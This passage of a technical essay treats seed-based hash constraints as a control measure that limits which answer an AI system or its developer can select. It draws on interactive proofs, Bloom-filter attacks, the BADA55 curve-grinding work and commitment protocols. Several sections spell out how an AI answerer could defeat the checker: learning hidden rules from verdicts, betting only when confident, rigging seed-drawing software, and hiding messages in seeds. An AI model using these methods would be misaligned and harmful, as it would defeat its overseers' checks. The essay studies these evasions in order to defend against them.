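Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser nevertheless proved in 1986 that public coins can replace secret ones in any interactive proof. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016), in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*, add that the replacement takes at most two extra rounds. The prover shows that the set of coin tosses for which it would have passed includes most of those the checker might have made, instead of passing one test with secret coins.

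In the network test, the set consists of all networks that relabelling either of the two can produce. This set is twice as large when the two networks differ as when they are the same. (The full protocol also counts each network's symmetries, to make the factor exactly two.) The prover can show that the set has the larger size without the checker hiding anything.

The theorem concerns whether a claim is true. It doesn't stop an answerer from choosing among several correct answers, but the set-size protocol behind the theorem helps with the choice of m.

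### Proving that many answers pass

Suppose the answerer claims that at least K answers pass the checker's ordinary test. If K were the number of all possible strings, the checker could pick a string at random and ask for proof that it passes. *Lecture 15* (Sudan and Glasser, 2007) starts from this case. Passing answers are usually a tiny fraction of all strings, so the checker uses a hash function to map strings into a smaller space that the passing ones would largely fill.

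The checker sets the number of hash values, M, to 2K. It draws a random hash function h, picks a random target y from the M values, and sends both h and y to the answerer. The answerer returns an answer x, and the checker accepts it if x passes the ordinary test and h(x) = y.

Each member of S hits the target with probability 1/M, so the probability that some member hits it is at most |S|/M. For a lower bound, subtract the probability that two members both hit it. Any given pair does so with probability 1/M², and S contains fewer than |S|²/2 pairs, so

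|S|/M − |S|²/(2M²) ≤ P(some member of S hits y) ≤ |S|/M.

With M = 2K, a set of K answers contains a hit with probability at least 3/8, and a set of K/2 answers with probability at most 1/4. In a thousand runs, each with fresh h and y, an honest answerer with K passing answers succeeds about 375 times, while an answerer with half as many can succeed only about 250 times, whatever its strategy. A pass mark of 312 separates the two cases, since it is about four standard deviations from each expected count. The factor of two between the cases is arbitrary, and *Primes via Zeros* (2025) notes that 1.9 would also work.

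In *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025), the same protocol takes two messages. The checker sends a random string and the prover replies. A fixed rule then decides the outcome, so anyone who has both messages can repeat the decision.

Every answer that meets an open hash constraint is already one run of this protocol, with 0 as the target. If S had fewer than 2^20 members, the probability of any survivor at m = 2^30 would be below one in a thousand, so a single survivor is good evidence that S has at least 2^20 members.

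A list of survivors is better evidence. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) states a lemma that applies here: the number of survivors is within a fraction γ of |S|/m with probability at least 1 − m/(γ²|S|). In the earlier example, where |S| = 2^40 and m = 2^30, the number is within a quarter of 1,024 with probability at least 63/64. If S had only 2^39 members, about 512 would survive, and the chance of 900 or more would be below 1%. So an answerer that lists 900 different survivors has almost certainly shown that S has more than 2^39 members. To find them, it has to go through nearly a trillion valid answers, unless it can exploit the structure of h.

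The answerer can't overstate |S| in this way, but it can understate it by withholding answers. Suppose S has 2^40 members and the answerer produces only enough survivors to prove 2^30. A checker who wants to leave about a thousand survivors would then set m to 2^20 instead of 2^30. The bound on favoured answers rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and about a million answers survive. The checker can't tell whether the answerer could have proved more.

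The count also includes any padding the checker hasn't removed. It gives no information about |D|, because the checker doesn't test whether an answer is favoured.

### Proving that few answers pass

To catch an understatement, the checker would need proof that S is small. Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* introduced a protocol for this. The checker must hold a random member s of S that the prover doesn't know. The checker draws a hash function h with M possible values and sends the prover h and h(s). The prover then has to name s.

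If |S| is much smaller than M, s is probably the only member of S with its hash value, and a prover with unlimited computing power can find it. If |S| is much larger than M, many members share that value and the prover has to guess. By Fortnow's bounds, an honest prover succeeds with probability at least 90% when |S| is at most M/10, and any prover succeeds with probability at most 10% when |S| is more than 80M.

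The protocol fails if the answerer knows s, because it can then name s however large S is. The checker therefore can't get s from the answerer. The checker could ask a second AI system for it, but would have to trust that system to choose at random and trust that the answerer couldn't guess the choice. In any case, a checker who already had a random passing answer could use it, since the constraints were meant to produce one.

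A short proof without such a secret is unlikely to exist in general. The extreme case of a small set is an empty one, where no answer passes. Fortnow cites a result by Boppana, Håstad and Zachos that if every claim that no answer passes had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. With many rounds, public coins are enough, because the Sum-Check protocol can prove the exact size of S if the answerer is powerful enough to count over all strings.

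### What public coins cost an honest prover

Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem does not account for how hard the prover has to work. In the secret-coin network test, the prover only has to tell two networks apart, but in the public version it has to find a relabelled network whose hash matches a random value. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, note that a direct implementation of the switch from secret to public coins takes an honest prover exponential time.

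Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, proved that no general method for replacing secret coins with public ones can avoid a large increase in the prover's work if it runs the original prover and verifier as black boxes, without looking inside them. Arnon and Rothblum extended this to proofs whose honest prover runs in polynomial time, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). In their example, the prover has to show that two circuits never produce the same output, and a third circuit gives it a shortcut for telling their outputs apart. The shortcut lets the prover complete the secret-coin proof with little computation, but it doesn't do the same for a black-box public-coin replacement. Hada, in *A Note on Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*,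 reached a similar negative result for methods that may also examine the input, under a non-standard assumption.

Arnon and Rothblum also found conditions under which the prover stays efficient. Each proof with a polynomial-time prover has a particular function associated with it, and the prover stays efficient if that function can be reversed efficiently and the original proof rarely accepts false claims. The prover also stays efficient if someone can efficiently estimate how many of the checker's possible coin sequences fit the conversation so far. Prover and checker can then build a typical conversation piece by piece with public coins, although this takes many more rounds. The estimate is easy if the checker tosses so few coins that the prover can list every outcome. Arnon and Rothblum used this to test whether a network is bipartite, meaning that its points split into two groups with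 links only between the groups.

Public coins also require a wider gap between the chances of accepting true and false claims. Goldreich and Leshkowitz trace this to Goldwasser and Sipser's method. In each round, the prover groups the checker's possible messages by how many coin sequences support them, and the protocol continues with the group that has the most total support. Nobody tests the other groups, so a dishonest prover can exaggerate their size and gain a factor of about n, the number of coins, per round. Goldreich and Leshkowitz instead choose a group at random, in proportion to its claimed support. This reduces the gain to a constant factor per round, and they proved that their method can't do better.

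An AI system may therefore be able to pass a test that uses secret coins but not the public-coin test that replaces it. With a hash constraint, secrecy has the opposite effect and makes the constraint harder to satisfy.

### A filter that the answerer cannot see

If the answerer doesn't know h, each answer passes with probability 1/m, so the checker needs about m answers to get one it can use. When the constraint is open, the answerer still has to search through about as many candidates, but it does so privately and delivers only one answer.

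The checker must destroy rejected answers before anyone reads them. Otherwise, the answerer could submit a favoured answer first, and people would read it even if it was rejected. An automatic test still has to process every submission, and each one is another chance to exploit a bug in the test program, so there would be about a billion chances at m = 2^30.

The filter doesn't protect the checker against a single blind answer. Its verdict doesn't depend on the content, so it removes favoured and ordinary answers at the same rate. It helps only by making the answerer run out of favoured answers. Suppose D has ten members and m is 10,000. The answerer can submit all ten first, but with probability at least 99.9% none passes, and it has to continue with ordinary answers. If D is several times larger than m, the answerer can keep submitting favoured answers until one passes.

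Hiding the constraint also doesn't leave the answerer with less choice. An answerer that doesn't know h can submit its answers in order of preference, and the first to pass will be the one it would have picked had it known h. The checker can prevent this by collecting a large batch before testing anything and then picking at random among the answers that pass, but this makes the hash function unnecessary. The checker could simply ask for B different valid answers, draw one at random and destroy the rest, which would select a favoured answer with probability at most |D|/B.

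### How feedback leaks the seed

If the answerer learns which answers passed, it can work out a hidden constraint. For example, a single secret rule might require the number of ones in certain positions of an n-bit answer to be odd, or to be even. The answerer doesn't know which of the n positions count or whether the total must be odd or even, so there are n + 1 unknown bits. Each verdict gives one linear equation in those bits, so n + 1 independent verdicts reveal the rule. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, describe the standard method, Gaussian elimination, which a computer can carry out quickly. If the answers that interest the answerer differ in only 40 positions, 41 independent verdicts are enough.

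With several rules, the leak depends on how much the checker reports. If it reports a verdict on each rule, n + 1 answers reveal all the rules at once. A single overall verdict reveals much less, because a rejection shows only that the answer broke at least one rule, while an acceptance shows that it met them all. With ten rules and 40 varying positions, the answerer needs a little over thirty acceptances to identify every answer of that kind that passes, which takes about 33,000 submissions. If the checker reuses the seed, the answerer can then submit whichever passing answer it prefers.

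Errors in the verdicts make the rules much harder to learn. Gaussian elimination adds many verdicts, so the errors accumulate. If a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, a sum of ten is right only about 50.05% of the time. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues tolerates such errors, but its running time is 2^O(n/log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than the time needed to try every rule. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) notes that the problem seems intractable even at a low error rate. A checker could therefore report unreliable verdicts while acting on the correct ones. But the answerer may later find out which answer the checker used, perhaps from the next question.

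Verdicts can also leak through training, if a developer rewards a model for answers that passed. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), a small network trained on random odd-or-even rules did no better than chance once the inputs reached about 30 bits. But *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that such training can learn these rules with small batches and a carefully chosen starting point. The 2017 result also offers little reassurance about current AI agents, which can save verdicts and run Gaussian elimination on them as an ordinary program.

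### Inputs chosen against a secret hash function

*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) studies this kind of leak in general. A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set. It accepts every member and wrongly accepts other inputs with small probability. The usual analysis assumes the inputs are unrelated to the filter's random bits, just as the bound |D|/m assumes D is unrelated to the seed.

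One of their examples is a mail system that stores its list of approved senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer can open new accounts, email their own mailbox and see which messages get through. After fairly few tests, the spammer may find many more addresses that the filter wrongly accepts. An answerer that learns from verdicts how to get favoured answers past a hidden constraint is doing the same thing.

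In Naor and Yogev's model, the attacker makes a series of queries, choosing each after seeing the earlier results, and must then name a new input that the filter wrongly accepts. They proved that a filter that saves a useful amount of memory can withstand every efficient attacker only if one-way functions exist. Without them, the attacker could efficiently find random bits that fit all the results so far and use them to predict the filter's behaviour on new inputs.

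If one-way functions exist, a filter can be protected by scrambling each input with a secret-key cipher before it reaches the filter. This needs extra memory only for the key. Naor and Yogev's version was essentially as fast as an unprotected filter when it used the encryption hardware built into most processors. A checker can likewise scramble each answer before applying the odd-or-even rules, so that the answerer can no longer turn the verdicts into equations it can solve.

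This defence works only against an answerer with limited computing power. Against an unlimited one, the seed has to grow with the number of verdicts. If the hash values of any t + 1 answers are independent, the answerer learns nothing from t verdicts about the next answer's hash value. The seed for such a function needs about t + 1 times as many random bits as an answer has. Naor and Yogev rejected this option for Bloom filters, which have to be small, but a checker can store a larger seed. For a thousand verdicts on million-bit answers, the seed would take up about 125 megabytes.

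*Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) discusses two security tests for Bloom filters. In the Always-Bet test, the attacker has to name an input at the end, while the stricter Bet-or-Pass test lets it decline. The stricter test better models an AI answerer, which could submit harmless answers while it was unsure of the seed and try a favoured one only when it expected success.

### When secrecy is worth its price

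Keeping the seed from the answerer until the question is final takes little effort. The safest way is to draw the seed only then, because nobody can steal or leak a seed that doesn't exist yet. A checker who draws it earlier has to guard it and, to satisfy outsiders, prove later that it hasn't changed.

A hidden filter makes sense only if answers are easy to produce and safe to test in large numbers. Suppose the checker wants an input that crashes a program, and suspects that up to ten such inputs would also serve some other purpose. At m = 10,000, the answerer has to supply about 10,000 inputs, which a computer could test in minutes. Asking for 10,000 versions of a proof with 17 million lines would be impractical. Even for the crashing inputs, an open constraint drawn after the question gives the same bound with a single delivered answer, and outsiders can check the result. The filter is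 more useful when the answers already exist, for example when a system has delivered a large batch of designs before anyone thought of constraining its choice, but even then it is simpler to draw one design from the batch at random.

Secret coins are easier to justify when a test checks whether a claim is true and the available AI can pass the secret version but not the public one. But secrecy makes the result less convincing to others. A record of the network test convinces only someone who trusts that the checker kept its coins secret, because a prover that had seen them could have given the same correct replies even if the two networks were identical.

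## When the checker draws alone: choosing the seed to choose the answer

If the checker drew the seed alone, publishing it doesn't remove the need to trust the checker. Suppose the checker fixes the question and then draws a seed. The answerer knows nothing in advance, so the bound |D|/m limits what it can get, but that bound assumes a single draw. The checker can look at the result, discard the seed and draw again, and D may be the set of answers the checker favours.

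Let p be the probability that a random seed gives a result the checker likes. The probability that T independent seeds all fail is (1 − p)^T, so

P(at least one of T seeds gives a preferred result) = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

If an honest draw would give the result the checker wants with probability p, a checker that privately tries T seeds finds that result with probability about Tp while Tp is small. The probability reaches 63% at T = 1/p and 99% at T = 4.6/p. With a million private tries, the checker will probably get a result that an honest draw would give once in a million times. T tries give the checker log₂ T bits of steering, or about 20 bits for a million tries. For a hash constraint, trying T seeds raises the bound from |D|/m to T|D|/m, the same effect that trying q wordings had for an answerer that knew the seed.

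### One policy out of a thousand

Suppose a government wants an AI's advice on how to license AI models, and a developer puts the question to its own model. A thousand recommendations pass the published test, and the developer wants the only one that would exempt its products. To show that nobody picked the answer, the developer adds a hash constraint with m = 1,000, which leaves one recommendation on average.

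In an honest draw, the exemption survives one time in a thousand. The developer would prefer a seed that leaves it as the only survivor, because the model then has nothing else to return. If the hash values are independent, a random seed has this result with probability (1/1,000)(999/1,000)^999, or about 0.00037. A developer who privately tries a thousand seeds has a 31% chance of finding one that works, and trying 12,500 raises the chance to 99%. Each seed takes at most a thousand hash evaluations, so an ordinary computer finishes the search in seconds.

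A developer who picks the seed to get a particular recommendation has made the choice in place of the model, even if every later step is honest. The developer publishes the question, the test and the seed, the model returns the only recommendation that meets the constraint, and anyone can recompute the hash.

Even without the whole list of passing recommendations, a developer that knows its favourite passes can try seeds until the favourite survives, which takes about a thousand attempts. On average, one other recommendation also survives. A model that picks at random among the survivors will return the favourite 63% of the time.

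The checker can rig odd-or-even rules without a search if it writes them out itself. For each rule, it picks random positions, counts the 1s at those positions in its favourite answer, and requires an odd or even count to match. The favourite then meets every rule, however large m is. The rules look exactly like honestly drawn rules that the answer happened to meet, so no statistical test of the seed can detect the rigging.

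*Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (Mell, Kelsey and Shook, 2019) distinguishes controlling a random number, which means setting it deliberately, from influencing it, which means biasing it towards preferred values. A checker that writes the rules to fit an answer has control. It loses that control if it must publish a short seed that a standard cryptographic hash function expands into the rules, because it can't work backwards from the rules it wants to a seed. It can still influence the rules by trying seeds one by one.

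### Answers in hand, or many secret runs

A checker that has at least one passing answer can test seeds against it without involving the answerer again. The checker might have written the answer itself, guessed it, or received it in an earlier conversation with the answerer. The search requires only hash evaluations and leaves no trace outside the checker's computer, except perhaps a record of any earlier conversation.

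A checker that holds no answers can run the answerer under many seeds and publish one run. It only has to recognise a result it likes, so this works even for questions whose answers it could not have guessed, and it works with weight constraints too. But every seed requires a full search by the answerer. In the policy example, the developer would need about 1,600 runs on average to get its favourite recommendation, or about 32 if any of fifty would satisfy it. The unpublished runs leave usage logs and bills. If the checker rents the model from another company, that company has the logs, but a developer running its own model can delete them.

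A reader can't detect either practice from a single published transcript, because an honest run would produce the same record. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty with official decisions. Publishing a rule doesn't show that officials followed it in a particular case, especially when the rule involves chance. Someone selected for a tax audit may still wonder whether an official singled them out.

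A result can be suspicious, but only to an outsider who knew beforehand what the checker wanted, because a critic can find a motive for almost any recommendation afterwards. A pattern across several draws is stronger evidence. Suppose critics named the developer's favourite before each of three independent draws, and each draw produced it at odds of one in a thousand. The chance of that happening by coincidence would be one in a billion. With only one draw, an outsider needs records beyond the transcript, so rules against hidden repeat runs have to make the checker keep them.

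### The BADA55 curves

Cryptographers have calculated how likely this kind of search is to succeed. Much of the encryption on the internet uses elliptic curves, which are equations whose coefficients a standards body chooses once for everyone. Some curves are easy to break, and designers test for the known weaknesses. But a designer who secretly knew of another weakness could search for a curve that had it and make that curve the standard. *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) explains that if the weakness affects a fraction ε of acceptable curves and the designer can choose among N of them, the chance of finding a weak one is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is the same as the grinding formula.

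To allay this suspicion, several standards compute the coefficients by hashing a published seed and call the resulting curves "verifiably random". In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed that whoever chooses the seed can still try many seeds until one gives a curve with the property they want. As a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness, they required a coefficient to begin with the hexadecimal characters BADA55EC, which happens by chance once in 2^32. Only about one curve in 2^15 passed their public security tests, so finding a curve that met both conditions took roughly 2^47 seeds. A cluster of 41 graphics cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second, found one within seven hours. At that speed, a single card could hash 2^30 seeds in about six seconds.

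The same group, writing as the BADA55 Research Team in *New VR curves* (2017), says the whole search covered about 2^50 curves in two days. The group published three of them, each with a seed and a hash that anyone can check. It points out that this check confirms only the hash computation. A curve would pass even if its designer had used no randomness.

The German Brainpool consortium tried to remove the designer's freedom by taking its seeds from the digits of π and e. Cryptographers call such values "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". But someone still has to decide which constant to use and how to turn its digits into a curve. Bernstein and colleagues varied these decisions:

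- 17 constants, such as π, e and cos(1), and their reciprocals
- about two places to start reading the digits, and a choice between rounding and cutting off, worth a further factor of 1.5
- 10 hash functions
- 9 ways to attach a counter
- 6 input lengths and 2 byte orders
- 8 ways to derive one coefficient's seed from the other's

These multiply to about 880,000 procedures, close to 2^20, and Bernstein and colleagues went through them in a few hours. This time they looked for BADA55 anywhere in a coefficient, which has a probability of about 2^−17, and several procedures produced it. They published one that starts from cos(1) and another that starts from e. Using the same string twice helped show that they had chosen it beforehand, rather than picking out an odd pattern after seeing the results.

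They also counted the choices left to a designer who promises the smallest acceptable coefficients or the fastest secure curve. The last column of the table converts the number of choices into bits of steering.

| How the designer justifies the curve | Acceptable curves to choose from | Bits of steering |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Any curve that passes the public tests | No fixed limit |
| Hash of a published seed | About 2^35 from two days of computing | 35, or more with more computing |
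| Hash of a natural constant | About 2^20 tried, over 2^30 available | 20 to 30 |
| Smallest acceptable coefficients | 294,912 | 18 |
| Fastest secure curve | Fewer than 960 | Under 10 |

Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, points out that computing power limits the search when the designer can choose any seed, whereas the number of arbitrary decisions in the procedure limits it when the seed must come from a constant such as π. The second limit is too loose for the policy example. If the developer could choose among 880,000 plausible ways to derive its seed from a natural constant, about 320 of them would leave its favourite as the only survivor. Even with only 960 ways, it would have a 30% chance of finding one that does this.

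Publishing a procedure also doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. Bernstein and colleagues discovered that the procedure in Brainpool's 2005 standard doesn't generate any of the standard's own curves below 512 bits. They found no earlier mention of the mismatch.

### Lost evidence

Bernstein and colleagues do not claim that anyone has sabotaged a real standard. The curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000 show how hard it is to settle such a question later. *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, by Valsorda, reports that Jerry Solinas generated the seeds for these curves at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1997. In correspondence that Bernstein and Lange reprint in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (2024), Solinas told them he recalled hashing a humorous message but could not remember its exact wording or the details of the hashing. He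 regretted this because disclosing them would have proved the team's innocence.

Valsorda and a group of donors offered $12,288 for the original messages. Only one hash in every few hundred gives a usable curve, so even an honest designer had to discard many candidates. Even the messages would not be a complete guarantee, as Valsorda concedes, because someone could have tried many phrases before settling on one.

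Valsorda nevertheless trusts the curves, citing Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes. They argue that even with full control of the seeds, the NSA would have needed to know of a class of weak curves so large that other researchers would surely have found it within 25 years. Bernstein and Lange reply that the size of a class doesn't make its weakness easier to discover. They say researchers find weaknesses by studying possible attacks, and most of the relevant experts are busy with other topics.

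Koblitz and Menezes's argument may be right about curves, but it doesn't apply to AI answers, because grinding for an answer doesn't require a secret discovery. The developer in the policy example only has to read the recommendations to see which one exempts its products.

### Whether to trust the checker

One can object that all this guards against the wrong party. The checker adds the constraint because it distrusts the answerer, and it has no reason to undermine its own precaution. A checker that wanted a particular policy could also write the recommendation itself or slant the question and the test.

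The objection holds when only the checker will rely on the answer, but not when the checker presents the answer to others as one that nobody picked. If the developer wrote the recommendation itself, readers would discount it as lobbying. Critics can read a slanted question or test and point out the slant, but they can't tell from a seed, which is a meaningless string of bits, why the developer kept it.

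The checker may well have such a motive if it is also the answerer's developer. A developer may want its model to look capable or safe, and it can publish the run that looks best. It also controls the logs that would reveal the other runs. Other checkers have a stake in the answer itself, as a ministry does when it has already decided on a policy and wants support for it. Mell and colleagues designed their system for cases where whoever produces the random numbers has a financial incentive to cheat. Their examples of public draws include school places, jury duty and immigration applications.

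Even a checker with no stake may use software that the answerer has influenced, for example by writing or revising the program that draws the seed. Suppose the program secretly tries 2^20 seeds and keeps the one that suits the answerer best. This helps the answerer as much as choosing among 2^20 wordings of the question, which was enough to make the one-in-a-million bound useless. The institution running the program would believe it had made a single honest draw. The program could also hide a message in its choice of seed, much as a prisoner can hide one from a warden in the random part of a digital signature.

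Redrawing can also bias a result when no one intends to cheat. Suppose a reviewer draws a new seed whenever an answer looks implausible, and half of all answers look implausible to that reviewer. Every accepted answer then agrees with the reviewer's expectations, so the reviewer has steered the result by one bit.

Drawing alone is therefore acceptable when the checker is the only one relying on the answer and the answerer can't affect the software that draws the seed. It is also acceptable when the checker clearly doesn't care which answer it gets. For example, a mathematician who wants any correct proof of a theorem has little reason to try seed after seed to get a particular one.

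A large m gives some protection in other cases, if a standard hash function expands a short seed into the rules. At m = 2^80, a checker who wanted one exact text to survive would need about 2^80 tries, which would take the 41 graphics cards more than five million years. But few checkers care about the exact text. The developer wants an exemption for its products, and if one passing recommendation in a thousand contains one, about a thousand runs will produce it, however large m is.

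## Committing to the seed in advance, and drawing it jointly

A checker can give up the chance to redraw by committing to a seed before anyone fixes the question. A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares it to a locked box that one person hands to another while keeping the key. The commitment is binding because the person who handed over the box can no longer change its contents, and hiding because the recipient can't see them until they get the key.

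A draw with a commitment has five steps:

1. The checker draws a seed in private.
2. The checker publishes a commitment to the seed.
3. The checker fixes and publishes the question, the test and m.
4. The checker opens the commitment by publishing the seed, and anyone can confirm that the two match.
5. The answerer searches for an answer that passes the test and satisfies the constraint.

Hiding keeps the answerer from knowing the seed during step 3, when it might still influence the wording. Binding keeps the checker from switching to another seed once the question is public.

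The simplest commitment is a cryptographic hash of the seed together with some random padding. To open it, the checker publishes the seed and the padding, and anyone can recompute the hash. Without padding, an answerer could find a 30-bit seed by hashing all billion possibilities and comparing the results with the commitment. Choi (2025), in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings*, notes that a hash of the value alone is enough if the value comes from a sufficiently large range.

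### The airport checkpoint

In a 2012 blog post, Edward Felten, who later wrote *Accountable Algorithms* with Kroll and colleagues, designed an airport checkpoint that searches 5% of travellers. Anyone selected should be able to verify afterwards that the choice was random. In the morning, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) chooses a number R and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q, and the sum K = R + Q becomes the key for the day. When a traveller arrives, a public function of K and the traveller's name determines whether to search them, selecting about one name in twenty. At the end of the day, the TSA opens the commitment to reveal R, so travellers can compute K and check their own results.

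R, which the TSA chooses, keeps the key secret during the day, and Q, which comes from dice, makes it random. A reader objected that nothing guarantees that R is random, and Felten replied that it doesn't have to be, because the dice are. A commenter on Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* added that if the TSA chose R = 1 every morning, it still couldn't target anyone. The only effect would be that travellers could work out beforehand whether they would be searched.

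The scheme would fail without the dice, because a TSA that wanted to search a particular traveller could try about twenty values of R in private, commit to one that picked that name, and open it honestly in the evening.

### What a lone commitment leaves open

The five-step draw has no dice, so it has this weakness too. The developer in the licensing example may know months ahead what it will ask. It can then try seeds until it finds one that leaves its favourite recommendation as the only survivor, and commit to that seed. The commitment would prove that the developer chose the seed before publishing the question, but not before knowing it.

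A checker who can't foresee the question still knows the seed while writing the question, and can fit the wording to the seed just as an answerer with foreknowledge can.

The checker can also publish many commitments and open only one. A thousand sealed seeds would help the developer as much as a thousand private tries, even if it sealed them before knowing the question. Outsiders can prevent this only if they know where to look for commitments. A public register would be enough if it accepted one commitment per question and gave each a number that the published question had to cite.

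The checker can also refuse to open a commitment and say that it lost the file. Outsiders can't tell whether it lost the seed or disliked it. If the rules then allow a new draw, each refusal gives the checker another try. But refusals are public, so a checker that needs thousands of tries will attract attention long before it succeeds.

### Which property should be unconditional

Binding and hiding can each hold unconditionally, even against unlimited computing power, or only computationally, meaning that breaking them would take too long. Damgård and Nielsen give an example of each combination using RSA, an encryption system whose security depends on how hard it is to factor a large number N into its two primes.

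In the unconditionally binding scheme, the committer picks a random number x whose last binary digit is the bit, encrypts x with RSA and publishes the result. An RSA encryption has only one decryption, so no amount of computing lets the committer open it to a different bit. But anyone who factors the RSA modulus N can read the bit.

In the unconditionally hiding scheme, the receiver supplies N, a suitable exponent q and a number y = x^q mod N, and keeps x secret. The committer picks a random r and publishes r^q mod N to commit to 0, or y · r^q mod N to commit to 1. Both are uniformly distributed, so nobody can learn the bit from the published number, even by factoring N. A committer who could open the same number as both 0 and 1 would know an r₀ and an r₁ with r₀^q = y · r₁^q mod N. Then r₀/r₁ mod N would be x, and computing x from y means breaking RSA.

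No two-party scheme can have both properties unconditionally. If a commitment to 0 hides its content perfectly, there must also be a way to open it as 1, because otherwise a receiver with unlimited time could try every opening and rule out 1. A committer with unlimited time could then find that opening and use it. Damgård and Nielsen point out that the argument assumes each side sees everything the other sends, so it may not apply to schemes with several parties or noisy channels. It also doesn't apply if a notary keeps the seed in a paper envelope, but then everyone has to trust the notary.

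The choice between unconditional hiding and unconditional binding depends on whom the checker's audience fears more. Hiding should be unconditional if the answerer has more computing power, because an answerer that breaks the hiding learns the seed while the question can still change. If outsiders fear the checker more, binding should be unconditional, because a checker that breaks the binding can open the commitment to any seed it chooses.

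When a developer checks its own model, the checker can use the model's abilities, so it can solve any problem the model can. Unconditional hiding would then leave outsiders hoping that the model can't break the binding. Since outsiders fear this checker most, the binding should be unconditional, and the checker should keep the time between the commitment and the final question short.

*Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* (Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) shows that unconditional hiding, up to a negligible error, is possible if any one-way function exists. A checker who wants it therefore doesn't have to assume that factoring is hard. The paper also gives a general reason to prefer unconditional hiding, which is that binding usually matters only while a protocol runs, whereas a value that nobody opens may have to stay secret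 for decades, even from future computers. That reason matters little here because the checker publishes the seed within hours or days.

### What an answerer might break

Computational assumptions become less safe over time, and AI may speed this up. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Manuel Blum (1981) assumed that nobody could factor a 160-digit number within five years, even with a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers. In September 2026, researchers set two factoring records with the help of AI coding agents (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Eric Lu factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*), and Stephen Weis then factored a 270-digit (896-bit) number with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

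*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the second record took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time, and used existing factoring software that Weis had adapted with Claude's help. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found methods that need less computation to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit one.

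A checker who uses 2048-bit numbers is therefore safe from the methods behind these records. A short deadline also helps. Fitting thirty GPU-years into ten days takes about 1,100 GPUs running throughout, and reading an 896-bit commitment within an hour would take about 260,000, even if the work divided perfectly. But people set these records with released models and known algorithms. The most worrying answerer may be a newer model, which could use a better algorithm that it hasn't disclosed. With unconditional hiding, the checker doesn't have to guess what such an answerer can compute.

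### Flipping a coin by telephone

The checker can use Blum's protocol instead of the dice at the checkpoint. In Blum's example, Alice and Bob have divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car by flipping a coin over the telephone. Neither trusts the other to toss it and report the result. In the version Damgård and Nielsen describe, Alice commits to a random bit a, Bob sends a random bit b, and Alice then opens her commitment. The result is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

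The result is a fair coin if either of them chooses at random. Bob can't choose b based on a because the commitment hides a, and Alice can't change a after seeing b because the commitment binds her. Without a commitment, whoever spoke last would decide the outcome. Choi compares this to rock-paper-scissors, which is fair only if both players show their hands at the same time.

Blum's original version hides Alice's choice unconditionally, meaning that Bob can only guess it even with unlimited computing power. Bob sends a number n that is the product of two primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alice picks a random x and sends x² mod n. That square has four square roots, which an easily computed quantity called the Jacobi symbol divides into two pairs. Bob guesses which pair contains x, and the coin is heads if he is right. Alice could cheat by revealing a root from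 the other pair, but to find one she would have to factor n. She also has to test n first, because for some badly formed numbers all the roots have the same Jacobi symbol, and Bob would know the answer. Blum's test accepts a bad n with probability 2^−80.

To draw a seed jointly, the checker commits to a string a, then fixes and publishes the question. A second contributor then sends a string b of the same length. The checker opens a, and the seed is the bitwise XOR of a and b. Grinding before the commitment is useless, because any a combined with a random b gives a random seed. The checker also can't fit the question to the seed, because it doesn't know b while writing the question. The bound |D|/m holds for answers that the checker favours if b is random, and for answers that the contributor or the answerer favours if a is random and hidden.

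The order matters more than with a commitment alone. The contributor must send b after the question is final, and the checker must have made only one commitment by then. A checker who had committed to a thousand values of a could wait for b and then open whichever one gave the best seed.

### The last party to open

The checker still learns the seed before anyone else. Once b arrives, it can compute a XOR b in private and refuse to open its commitment if it dislikes the result. Choi calls this the last-revealer attack and notes that nobody can distinguish the attacker from an honest participant whose connection has failed.

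In the dispute over the car, if Bob tosses his own coin whenever Alice refuses to open her commitment, she can refuse every time she would lose. She then wins half of those cases too, which raises her chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. Blum's solution was to have both sides sign their messages, so that a judge can force anyone who dislikes the outcome to complete the protocol. That works for a divorced couple, but a court can't recover a seed that the checker has deleted.

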